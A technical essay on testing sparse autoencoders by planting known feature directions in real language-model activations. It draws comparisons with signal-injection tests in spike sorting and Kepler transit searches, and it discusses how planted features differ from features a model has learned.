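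Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity to firing rates in Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that sets targets for how often latents fire. In a synthetic test, it recovered all 128 features when its targets covered the true range of rates, but only 3.9% of them when the targets didn't. Chanin also repeated part of the audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and the correlation between SCR and the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These correlations are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

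With real activations, the experimenter no longer has to choose properties such as the background's covariance, the number of competing features and how often they occur together, but still chooses the planted directions. Directions drawn uniformly before whitening are not uniform afterwards, so a comparison of the two kinds of preprocessing could reproduce Xiao and Wilson's reversal. A careful test would plant some directions drawn in the original coordinates and others in the whitened coordinates, and report the results separately.

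### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have planted sparse directions in real language-model activations and then trained a new SAE on the modified activations. A forum post or unpublished code may contain such a test, but there are no published hybrid results yet to compare with the synthetic ones.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on synthetic vectors and on 768-dimensional language-model activations, but keeps the two kinds of data separate.

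Some other tests come close to planting known directions in real activations. Chanin cites work on models that play Othello and chess, where researchers know the position of every piece and can label each activation correctly. However, they don't know which direction the model uses for a knight on a given square. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers for testing whether researchers can find a model's circuits, but it doesn't directly apply to SAEs.

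### What a hybrid test gains and loses

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design which fails under favourable assumptions has little hope on a real model. This lower-bound argument is a good defence of purely synthetic tests. They also use it to answer the common excuse that SAEs fail on language models because real features may not be linear. They think the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. The results do show that SAEs have problems even with linear features, but can't rule out that nonlinear features cause further problems in real models.

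The defence also holds only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters, and they may not be easier in how much their features overlap. Features in SynthSAEBench overlap more than random directions would in a large modern model, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the amount reasonable for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The 100-dimensional data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are even more crowded, so an SAE design that fails there might do well on a model with thousands of dimensions.

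The same defence applies to a hybrid test, with fewer doubts about the background. A planted feature is exactly linear and as sparse as the experimenter chooses, so an SAE's failure to recover a strong and fairly frequent one would be hard to excuse. If the same SAE design recovered comparable features in synthetic data, the difference would have to come from something in the real background.

| | Fully synthetic test | Hybrid test |
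|---|---|---|
| Known features | All | Planted ones only |
| Share of latents that are correct | Can be measured | Unknown for most latents |
| Background | Designed by the experimenter | Taken from a real model |
| Crowding of features | Adjustable | Set by the model, and unknown |
| Automatic explanations | Can't be tested | Can be tested if planted features follow the text |
| Training time per SAE | 15–20 minutes for SynthSAEBench | About 3–12 hours for Gemma-2-2B |

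The biggest drawback of a real background is that the experimenter no longer knows all the true features. Chanin could show that SCR scores a perfect SAE too low only because synthetic data allow an experimenter to build one. In a hybrid test, an SAE design could do well on the planted features by doing worse on the model's own, and the score wouldn't show it.

Long training times make small differences between designs hard to measure. To estimate a recovery rate of around 50% with a standard error of two percentage points, an experimenter needs about 625 planted features. At 15 features per run, each design requires 42 SAEs, which would take three weeks to train on one GPU at 12 hours each. Planting the same features for every design would reduce the noise in comparisons, and using a smaller model such as GPT-2 would take much less GPU time.

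An experimenter could test how much it matters that only the planted features are known, without using a language model. They could treat SynthSAEBench's own vectors as the background, plant 15 extra features in them, and score each SAE design on those 15 alone. They could then repeat this with new planted features and compare the resulting ranking with the one based on all the known features. If the rankings agreed, scores on planted features would be a reasonable guide to an SAE's overall quality, at least on data of this kind. If Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on all the known features but not on the planted ones, the planted features would be too unlike the rest to rank designs fairly.

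## Injection tests in spike sorting and planet searches

Neuroscientists and astronomers run tests closely similar to the missing SAE experiment, adding known signals to real recordings and counting how many their software finds. Neuroscientists can also verify some natural signals independently, so their results help show whether a good score on injected signals predicts a good score on natural ones.

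### How to make a hybrid recording

Neurons fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from many nearby neurons at once, and each neuron's spikes have a characteristic shape (a waveform) across neighboring electrodes. Spike sorting means working out which neuron fired each spike. A spike sorter outputs a list of units, or presumed neurons, and the times each one fired. Spike sorting is much like an SAE's task, because the recording is a sum of recurring patterns and both the patterns and their timing are unknown.

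A hybrid recording is a real recording with extra spikes of known shape and timing. To make theirs, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024, *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*) first ran their own sorter, Kilosort4, on three recordings from mouse brains. They averaged the spikes of each well-isolated unit and added 100 of these average waveforms back to each recording, eight electrode sites above or below the original position. The injected spikes came at random intervals averaging about half a second, and more often when nearby neurons were more active.

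Moving the waveform along the probe keeps its shape natural but lets a sorter distinguish the copy from the original neuron. The closest equivalent for an SAE is to take decoder directions from a trained SAE and apply the same random rotation to all of them. Both methods bias the injected signals toward ones that existing software can find.

Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, injected only ten units at a time to avoid changing the recording's properties. They also made the injected waveforms follow the probe's slow movement through the tissue, known as drift. They made five versions of each of 96 recordings, which gave 4,800 injected units in total. Kilosort4 found at least a loose match for 3,652 of them, and the older Kilosort2.5 did so for 3,046.

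Kilosort4 had also beaten Kilosort2.5 in the hybrid tests by Pachitariu and colleagues, so the two sorters ranked in the same order with 10 and with 100 injected units per recording. An experimenter could check whether two SAE designs also keep their order by planting 15 features per run and then 150. If they did, runs with 150 features would be enough to rank the designs and would need far fewer SAEs.

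### Error rates on injected and natural spikes

The best way to test a sorter on natural spikes is with a paired recording, in which a second electrode touches or enters one neuron and records its spikes directly. The sorter receives only the main recording, and researchers compare its output with the spikes from the second electrode.

Yger, Spampinato and colleagues (2018), in *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes*, tested their sorter, SpyKING CIRCUS, on both kinds of data. On hybrid recordings, the rates of missed and false spikes added up to less than 5%, as long as the injected spikes were clearly above the detection threshold. For paired recordings the team averaged the two rates instead of adding them, so the comparable hybrid figure is below 2.5%. The paired results were worse:

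| Paired recordings | Cases | Sorter's error | Trained classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, larger spikes | 37 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Retina, smaller spikes | 22 | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Rat cortex, larger spikes | 2 | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Rat cortex, smaller spikes | 24 | 67.8% | 64.0% |

The last column shows results for a classifier that the team trained on the true spike times to estimate the best possible performance. In the cortex, it did only slightly better than the sorter, so most of the errors there came from the difficulty of the recordings. Yger and colleagues point out that a real neuron's spikes vary in size and shape and tend to coincide with those of other neurons. Most injected spikes do not imitate these features.

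The hybrid error rate therefore underestimated the error rate for natural neurons, although the cortex comparison rests on only two cases with large enough spikes. This is a reason to vary the planted magnitudes in an SAE test and to make some planted features fire together with others. Reporting the score of a probe trained on the planted firing record would also show how much of the SAE's error is avoidable.

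### Rankings on simulated, hybrid and paired recordings

The ranking of the sorters might carry over even if their error rates don't. Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) made the largest comparison, in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*. They ran ten sorters on 650 recordings, mostly paired or fully simulated, with about 35,000 known units. No sorter was best in all 13 groups of recordings, and four were each among the most accurate in at least six groups.

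Kilosort2 had a higher average accuracy than the first Kilosort, especially on paired recordings. But on simulated recordings, particularly from four-electrode probes, the first Kilosort found more units with an accuracy above 0.8. Accuracy is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and 0.8 corresponds to an F1 of 0.89. The paired rankings are also fragile, because one group had only 15 neurons and a single wrongly split or merged unit could decide which sorter came first.

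The sorters' precision was also generally much lower than their recall on paired recordings, but often higher than their recall on simulated ones. Magland and colleagues suspect that the simulations do not reproduce the firing and noise in real recordings.

When Pachitariu and colleagues put real waveforms on an artificial background, the sorters' scores and ranking were similar to those on hybrid recordings. They also examined a simulation from *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, which computes waveforms from model neurons, and found that many of the waveforms were unlike any in real brains. They concluded that this mismatch explained why earlier work had found so many false positives from Kilosort. They were defending Kilosort, their own software, but the results suggest that an unrealistic signal can distort a test more than an unrealistic background. For SAEs, the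 choice of planted directions may therefore matter at least as much as the use of real activations.

None of these studies ranks the same set of sorters on both hybrid and paired recordings, so the two rankings can only be compared indirectly. Kilosort2 beat the first Kilosort on both the hybrid recordings of Pachitariu and colleagues and SpikeForest's paired recordings. It also beat IronClust and SpyKING CIRCUS on the hybrid recordings, but all three performed about equally on the paired ones.

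Pachitariu and colleagues say the sorters tied because the paired recordings were short and came from anesthetized animals, which made them easy to sort. *RT-Sort* adds that the neurons in such recordings are often unusually large and active. Sorters differ more on difficult signals. In the hybrid tests by Buccino and colleagues, Kilosort4's advantage was greatest for units with a low signal-to-noise ratio. A comparison of SAE designs should likewise include many planted features near the detection limit, because most designs may recover the strong ones.

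A sorter's lead on simulated data can also disappear on real data. In *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026) used simulations to choose the best method for each step of spike sorting, then combined these methods into a new sorter, Lupin. Lupin clearly outperformed Kilosort4 on their simulated recordings, with and without drift. On three real recordings, it found about as many good units as Kilosort4 on average, and fewer noise units. These counts rely on programs that label units automatically, so they are weaker evidence than a paired recording would give.

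Kilosort4 produced many false positives in the simulations of Garcia and colleagues, but no more than other sorters in those of Pachitariu and colleagues. Each team's sorter performed best on that team's simulations. Anyone who tunes an SAE design on planted features should therefore test it on a different background, with features that someone else has chosen.

In one set of simulated recordings in SpikeForest, a unit's signal-to-noise ratio helped predict how accurately IronClust sorted it, but for Kilosort2 and MountainSort4 only the firing rate helped predict accuracy. An indirect score might likewise track the recovery of planted features in TopK SAEs but not in Matryoshka SAEs, so it makes sense to validate the score separately for each design.

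### Injecting planets into Kepler data

NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of stars for nearly four years. A planet that passes in front of its star dims the star slightly once per orbit, and each pass is called a transit. Kepler's software, called the pipeline, combines repeated dips into a measure of signal strength, the multiple event statistic (MES), and its detection threshold is an MES of 7.1. To estimate how common planets are, astronomers need to know how many the pipeline misses. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (2013) notes that an early catalog lacked some planets whose signals were above the threshold.

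Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added one artificial planet to the image data for each of 146,295 stars and ran the pipeline as usual. For most stars, they chose the planet's size to give an expected signal strength (MES) between 0 and 20, from signals the pipeline never detects to ones it should always detect. The pipeline recovered 45,281 planets, or 31%. This overall rate is a poor measure of the pipeline because the team deliberately made many signals too weak to detect. The share recovered at each strength is more useful, and it levels off at about 90–95% for strong signals. An SAE's overall recovery rate would be just as uninformative without the strengths of the planted features.

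Strength is also hard to define. The pipeline's measured MES was typically 5% below the expected value, at least partly because the pipeline tries only a limited grid of periods, timings and durations, which rarely match a transit exactly. *The California-Kepler Survey. III* (2017) defined signal strength differently and got a detection curve about 15–25% lower. Two SAE studies could disagree by as much just because one included PC1 in the strength ratio or calculated the ratio from different tokens.

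Some signals were harder to find than others of the same strength. The pipeline detected 95–96% of strong signals with orbital periods of up to 300 days, but only 87–91% of those with the longest periods. Detection also depended on whether a star's noise was random from moment to moment or varied slowly. An SAE's detection limit could similarly differ between layers or kinds of text, even at the same strength ratio.

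An injected signal tests only the processing steps that come after the point where it is inserted. A transit added to the image data goes through every step, but this takes so much computing that only one is added per star. In separate experiments, the Kepler team added transits to the processed brightness measurements, which allowed about 600,000 trials on each of roughly 100 stars. With an SAE, planting features before normalization tests the whole procedure, and planting them afterwards tests only the SAE.

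An earlier study, *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2015), found that the pipeline fell short of its theoretical maximum but did better than some published estimates. Assumed detection rates had therefore caused errors in estimates of how common planets are. Without measurement, calculated thresholds for SAEs, such as the firing rate at which a feature becomes worth giving its own latent, could likewise be too high or too low.

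### Separate tests for false alarms

Injected signals show what a method misses, but not how often it reports something that isn't there. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) points out that a vetting program could maximize its detection rate by accepting every signal, but would then reject no false positives. SpikeForest scores only the unit that best matches each known neuron, so a sorter can likewise report any number of false units without lowering its score.

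To measure false alarms, the Kepler team altered the real data so that no planets were detectable. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) describes two methods. The first inverts the brightness measurements, so that a transit becomes a brightening, which the pipeline does not detect. The second, which *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025) also describes, scrambles the order of the seasonal observing periods, so that real transits no longer repeat regularly. Both methods preserve much of the noise, and anything the pipeline still detects is a false alarm.

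In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017), the vetting program accepted 119 of 28,735 such false alarms, or 0.4%. Even a rate this low can matter where real planets are rare. For example, if the program accepts all 10 planets and 0.4% of the 1,000 false alarms in a group of signals, 4 of the 14 accepted signals are false.

The catalog looked less reliable when tested with upside-down data than with scrambled data. Turning the data upside down preserved false alarms with periods near 372 days, which often come from image artifacts and are hard to reject, while scrambling removed many of them. The team also used the altered data to tune the vetting program, which could make the measured reliability too high. An SAE experimenter can avoid that problem by setting the matching threshold with one group of sham directions and measuring the rate of chance matches with another.

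Neither Kepler method would produce feature-free data for an SAE. If an experimenter reversed the sign of every activation, an SAE could reverse its directions and offsets and reconstruct the data equally well. Scrambling the order of the tokens would make no difference to an ordinary SAE, because it encodes each token separately. The astronomers could remove the planets and keep much of the noise because they knew that a transit dims the star and repeats on a schedule. Nobody knows enough about a language model's features to remove them all from its activations and leave the rest intact.

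### Signals of known form

Spikes and transits have a known physical form. Astronomers can calculate a transit's shape from the star, the planet and the orbit, and neuroscientists can copy a waveform from a neuron whose spikes they have recorded directly. The signals they inject may be simplified, but they represent events that are known to occur.

Planting a feature assumes that a language model's features are fixed directions with varying strengths. If that assumption is wrong, an SAE could recover every planted feature and still describe the model's own features poorly. In spike sorting, injected spikes made a sorter look too accurate even though their waveforms came from real recordings. Neuroscientists could measure the discrepancy because they had paired recordings, in which a second electrode recorded the same neuron, but there is no equivalent second measurement for a language model's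 features.

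## How planted features differ from features a model has learned

A planted test is informative about a model's own features only if planted features resemble them. Most differences between the two kinds probably make planted features easier to recover, but a few could make them harder to recover.

### The model does not use planted features

A model has learned to write its own features and read them later, but it has not learned to use a random planted direction. This difference does not directly affect an SAE trained on stored activations.

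A planted feature is probably easier for an SAE to recover than a learned one, because no other features in the same activation were computed from it. By a middle layer, the model has already used some learned features to compute others. After processing a name, for example, it may also represent the fact that the name has appeared before. An SAE has to separate these two features even though one follows from the other.

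Scores based on the model's output can underrate an SAE. Delisle and Tan note that researchers often choose which latents to study by how much damage removing them causes. Removing a latent for a planted feature might do no damage, so this method could overlook the latent even if the SAE had recovered the feature perfectly. Because of activation plateaus, this could happen even when the experimenter plants the feature in a running model. It is therefore safer to score the latent's direction and when it fires.

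### Training did not arrange the directions

Training can move a model's own directions to limit interference between overlapping features, but researchers add a planted direction after training. If training has moved the learned directions apart, a random planted direction has more interference than a learned one and is harder to recover. The difference should be small in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions hardly overlap.

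But learned features may not have well-separated directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. With only 200 dimensions, the autoencoders gave related words similar directions. This clustering weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

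The reason is that overlap can help when features occur together. In these autoencoders, the reading for word i, before the offset and ReLU, is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

where the sum covers all the other words. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.4. If both words occur, the reading for "Christmas" is 1.4 instead of 1. If only "December" occurs, the reading is 0.4, which a negative offset and a ReLU can remove. A planted feature that overlaps with "December" but fires independently of it gets the false readings with little of the benefit.

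SAEs have difficulty separating similar directions, and one latent may cover several of them. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because they are related. A random planted direction has only incidental interference, so on balance it is probably easier to recover than a learned direction that lies close to those of related features. To test this, an experimenter could plant some directions at a cosine of about 0.4 with a known natural feature, make each planted feature fire together with the natural one more often than chance, and compare their recovery with that of random directions.

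### Planted features are single directions

A planted feature lies along one line and adds exactly to the rest of the activation, but some learned features may not. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, a location feature could split into independent latitude and longitude parts, while a dog-breed feature splits into separate breeds that don't occur together.

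To find irreducible features, the team grouped SAE decoder directions by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the correct order. Days and months also did in Mistral 7B. Experiments that changed these representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

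Other studies have found similar manifolds. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows them for colours, years and dates, and *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) finds them for durations and the positions of cities.

But a circle doesn't prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues also found the months in a circle in their autoencoders, where each month was a separate feature with its own direction. The circle arose because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. Engels and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for days of the week in Mistral 7B, where the circle also reflected a continuous notion of time.

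The difference matters for an SAE. If a circle contains only seven points, seven latents can reconstruct it exactly with one active at a time. But suppose the experimenter plants a continuous circle

a(u cos θ + v sin θ)

where u and v are at right angles and θ can be any angle. Four latents along u, −u, v and −v could reconstruct every point exactly, but usually two would have to be active at once. If only one can be active, four evenly spaced latents leave about 18% of the feature's squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%.

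The usual scores would be misleading here. If eight latents split the circular feature, each fires on an eighth of the tokens where the feature is active, so even the best has an F1 of only 0.22. An experimenter who plants circles should therefore score groups of latents as well as single ones. A test that plants only single directions avoids this difficulty and could make an SAE look better than it is.

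### Independent timing

Planted features that fire at random avoid absorption and hedging, so they are probably easier to recover than natural ones. Related features seem to be common in real models. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on one of Google's embedding models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent behaved like a more general version of the other. One chain of these pairs went from a latent for food to one for potatoes to one for hash browns.

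An experimenter can check for this bias by planting the same directions twice, once with random timing and once alongside a realistic set of other features. The difference in recovery would measure how much the random timing helped.

### Added variance and unusual activations

Adding a vector to a model's activations increases their variance and can produce activations that the model would never produce itself. If the planted vector is large, the affected tokens form a group far from the others, which makes the feature easy to notice. In a running model, these unusual activations could make later layers behave abnormally.

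One possible repair is to move a natural feature instead of adding a new one. If a natural feature has direction w and strength f on a token, the experimenter can compute

x′ = x − fw + fu

With this fix, the feature still activates when it naturally would, with the same strength and alongside the same other features, but it now has a known direction. The total variance stays about the same. The fix depends on good estimates of w and f. If the estimate of w is slightly wrong, part of the original feature remains, and the SAE may learn a mixture of that part and u.

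### If the SAE recovers the planted features

An SAE has no information about where a feature came from, which is the best argument that an SAE that recovers planted features would also recover natural ones. A theorem by Peng and colleagues supports this argument. It applies when every activation is a sum of at most K atomic features ("atoms"), small groups of atoms don't nearly cancel, and every combination of K atoms occurs with enough variety in their strengths. Under these conditions, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K directions active at a time, and a dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must sometimes use at least 2K.

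In this theory, a planted direction is just one more atom. If an SAE recovers planted features that fire on 0.1% of tokens, it should also recover natural atoms of the same strength that fire on 1%, unless their timing or neighbours make them harder to recover.

The theorem assumes that natural features are atoms. Nobody has established this, and planted features can't test it. Even in spike sorting, where injected and natural signals have the same basic form, error rates on injected signals understated those on natural signals.

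Shi and colleagues warn against treating recovery percentages from synthetic data as a common rate, and the same caution applies to planted features. An SAE that recovers 90% of planted features doesn't necessarily recover 90% of natural ones. That figure is probably optimistic even for natural features with the same strength and firing rate.

### If the SAE misses them

Failing to recover a planted feature is stronger evidence than succeeding, by the same lower-bound argument that supports synthetic tests. If an SAE misses an isolated planted feature, there is little reason to expect it to find natural features that are equally strong and frequent but closely related to other features.

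The main objection is that the planting itself may have caused the failure. The experimenter may have planted too many features, for instance, or normalized the activations in a way that shrank the planted vectors. Natural features may also have advantages that planted ones lack, such as other features that occur with them and strengthen their readings.

Planting the feature alone, or training a probe on its firing record, can reveal some of these causes. Another useful test is to initialize one latent's decoder direction along u and then train the SAE normally. If the latent keeps that direction and the final loss is no worse than the ordinary SAE's, the ordinary SAE missed an available solution. If training turns the latent away from u, using it for something else probably gives a lower loss.

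Delisle and Tan tried this kind of start in GPT-2 SAEs by setting one latent's decoder direction along PC1 and letting it move freely during training. Across ten seeds, the median number of latents partly aligned with PC1 fell from 65 to one, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. However, the median content FVU worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. The starting point can therefore change which solution training reaches, and the solution closer to the known direction may reconstruct the activations less well.

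If an SAE still misses planted features after these checks, then SAEs with that design, width and number of active latents have trouble finding isolated features of that strength and firing rate. They might still find stronger or more frequent features.

### Comparing planted and natural features

The most direct way to measure the remaining bias is to score planted features alongside natural ones whose labels come from outside the SAE, such as from spelling or a list of cities. For each natural feature, the experimenter estimates its strength and firing rate, plants a feature that matches both, and scores the two the same way.

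To match the strengths of planted and natural features, the experimenter should calculate both strength ratios from the activations that the SAE receives, which include the planted feature. A natural feature adds to the variance along its own direction, which limits its ratio. If it fires on a share p of tokens and the rest of the activation varies independently, the ratio can't exceed 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at a firing rate of 1%. A planted feature's ratio has no such limit if the experimenter calculates it before planting. At the same firing rate, a ratio of 16 before planting becomes 8.5 afterwards.

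Peng and colleagues did something like the learned-feature half of this comparison on embedding models, using labels for word beginnings, cities and biological species. For each label, they chose the latent and cut-off with the best F1 on one part of the data, then measured F1 on the rest. The same procedure would work equally well for planted features.

Their results also show why both kinds of feature should be tested with the same SAE settings. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on 88–100% of words in each of four groups beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the main "a" latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words, because other latents fired on those words instead. Recovery of "a" improved again in much larger SAEs. The dip in recovery disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents.

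The labels for natural features may not match the model's own features, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean the SAE failed. A supervised probe can give a rough ceiling for the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SAE has an F1 of 0.85 on planted features and 0.55 on natural ones, while probes reach 0.98 and 0.90. The SAE then achieves 87% of the ceiling on planted features and 61% on natural ones. Part of this gap could still be because the model represents the labelled property with several features, which a probe can combine but a single latent can't. Scoring small groups of latents together would help show how much of the gap this explains.

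### Supervised dictionaries

Researchers have better labels for tasks in which they know what information the model needs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which name comes first.

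The team calculated a direction for each value of each attribute. For example, the direction for the answer Mary is the average activation on sentences with that answer minus the average on all sentences. The attributes vary independently in these sentences, so averaging largely cancels the effects of the other two. Together, the directions form a supervised dictionary. To change the answer from Mary to John, the team subtracted the Mary direction from the activation and added the John direction. They then checked whether the model made the same prediction as with the activation from a real John sentence.

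SAEs with an L1 penalty were much worse than the supervised dictionary at such edits when they could remove one latent and add another. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), were competitive. But the team had trained all of these SAEs on sentences from the task itself. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than the L1 SAEs trained on the task. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that the web-text SAEs controlled the model about as well as SAEs that were trained on the task but had their decoder directions set randomly and frozen.

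The earlier version also includes an experiment that closely resembles a hybrid test. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) used both names, but SAEs trained on its activations found many latents for the name that appears once and few for the repeated name. The features for the repeated name were slightly weaker. Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the stronger features from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more features the SAEs found for the repeated name.

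This is good evidence that a stronger natural feature can hide a weaker one in real activations, an effect the team calls occlusion. A planted feature might therefore fail only because a strong natural feature happens to fire on the same tokens. An experimenter could reverse the experiment by planting a feature on tokens where a labelled natural feature fires, then gradually increasing the planted feature's strength. The strength at which the natural feature's latent disappears would show how strongly the two compete.

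Supervised dictionaries have limits as a source of labels. The researchers choose the attributes, which may not be the ones the model uses. They must also work to identify good ones for each task. The sentences follow a template, so each contains one answer and one repeated name, whereas ordinary text contains a sparse mixture of features.

### SAGE

*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated part of this work. Its method changes one attribute at a time and estimates which connections between attention heads carry the difference to the model's output. It then calculates a supervised dictionary at those places from 10,000 sentences. Researchers still have to define the task and its attributes, but no longer need to know beforehand where the model processes them.

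The team applied SAGE to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, edits with the supervised dictionary succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a second task, continuing a repeated pattern, the edits succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models. The published SAEs did worse. In Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 latents produced the right answer in 40–50% of cases for one group of edits.

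Some of this difference may come from the way SAGE applies SAEs. SAGE was designed to test SAEs trained on the residual stream without training new ones for every attention head. It selects the active latents that point in roughly the same direction as a head's output and recalculates their strengths to fit that output. A poor edit could therefore result from this selection as well as from the dictionary. A planted test on the residual stream would avoid this step, but it would need natural labels there too.

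### Models trained to use a known structure

Another approach is to build the known structure into the model during training, so that the model has to use it. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a particular part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its activation on another input and required the output to change as it would in the algorithm. They also replaced the activations of unassigned parts and required the output to stay the same.

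In the 16 main models, both requirements held on every validation example. The distribution of weights was also closer to that of an ordinarily trained transformer than it was in models compiled directly from a program. But setting unassigned parts to zero changed the output, so the intended algorithm may not fully describe these models.

InterpBench's models use their known features, but they lack most of the natural background found in real language-model activations. Each model performs one task, and the largest one described in detail has only 64 residual dimensions. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because the models have too few features for the results to mean much. They suggest that models trained to perform many tasks at once would better test whether SAEs can separate features.

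### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer to ordinary language. It describes small language models, released in October 2026, that were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The main model has five layers, 256 residual dimensions and 8,192 neurons in each MLP. In each MLP, only the eight most active neurons contribute on any token, and each adds a fixed vector multiplied by its strength. The MLP's output is therefore exactly the kind of sum an SAE assumes, with every vector and strength known.

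Unlike planted directions, these vectors developed during training, and the model uses them to predict text. The neurons also seem meaningful. A language model's descriptions of them predicted where they would fire with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, the same numbers as the MLP. The average best cosine with the true vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder, 52.6% higher than the SAE's 0.465. The transcoder also had lower reconstruction error (0.010 against 0.038 as a share of the total) and still did better with other sparsity levels and designs.

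The SAE's score is above the roughly 0.23 expected from random directions, but it is surprisingly low for data that fit the SAE's assumptions exactly. Crowding alone can't explain the low score, because TopK recovered nearly all the features in the equally crowded synthetic data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when those features fired equally often. Uneven firing rates or related neurons firing together could explain it.

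This is the best available evidence that success on random, independent features may not carry over to learned ones. But a neuron is not necessarily a feature. If two neurons nearly always fire together, an SAE could reasonably represent both with one latent and still get a lower score for doing so.

The Sparse Transformer is less realistic in other ways. It is tiny, can model only simple stories and has an MLP designed to be sparse. The known vectors also describe only the MLP's output, not the full residual stream, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers.

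An experimenter could make an unusually clean comparison of planted and learned features by taking 100 neurons and replacing their vectors in the stored MLP outputs with random ones of the same length. The timing and strength of each neuron's activations would stay the same. Another 100 neurons with similar firing rates and strengths would keep their own vectors. The experimenter would then train a new SAE on these outputs, knowing the true directions of both the planted and the learned features.

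If the SAE recovered the random vectors much better than the learned ones, random planted directions would overstate how well it recovers learned directions. If it recovered both groups equally badly, the experimenter could repeat the test with random timing for the replaced vectors. A large improvement would suggest that natural timing is the main obstacle to recovery, and that planted features need to copy it.
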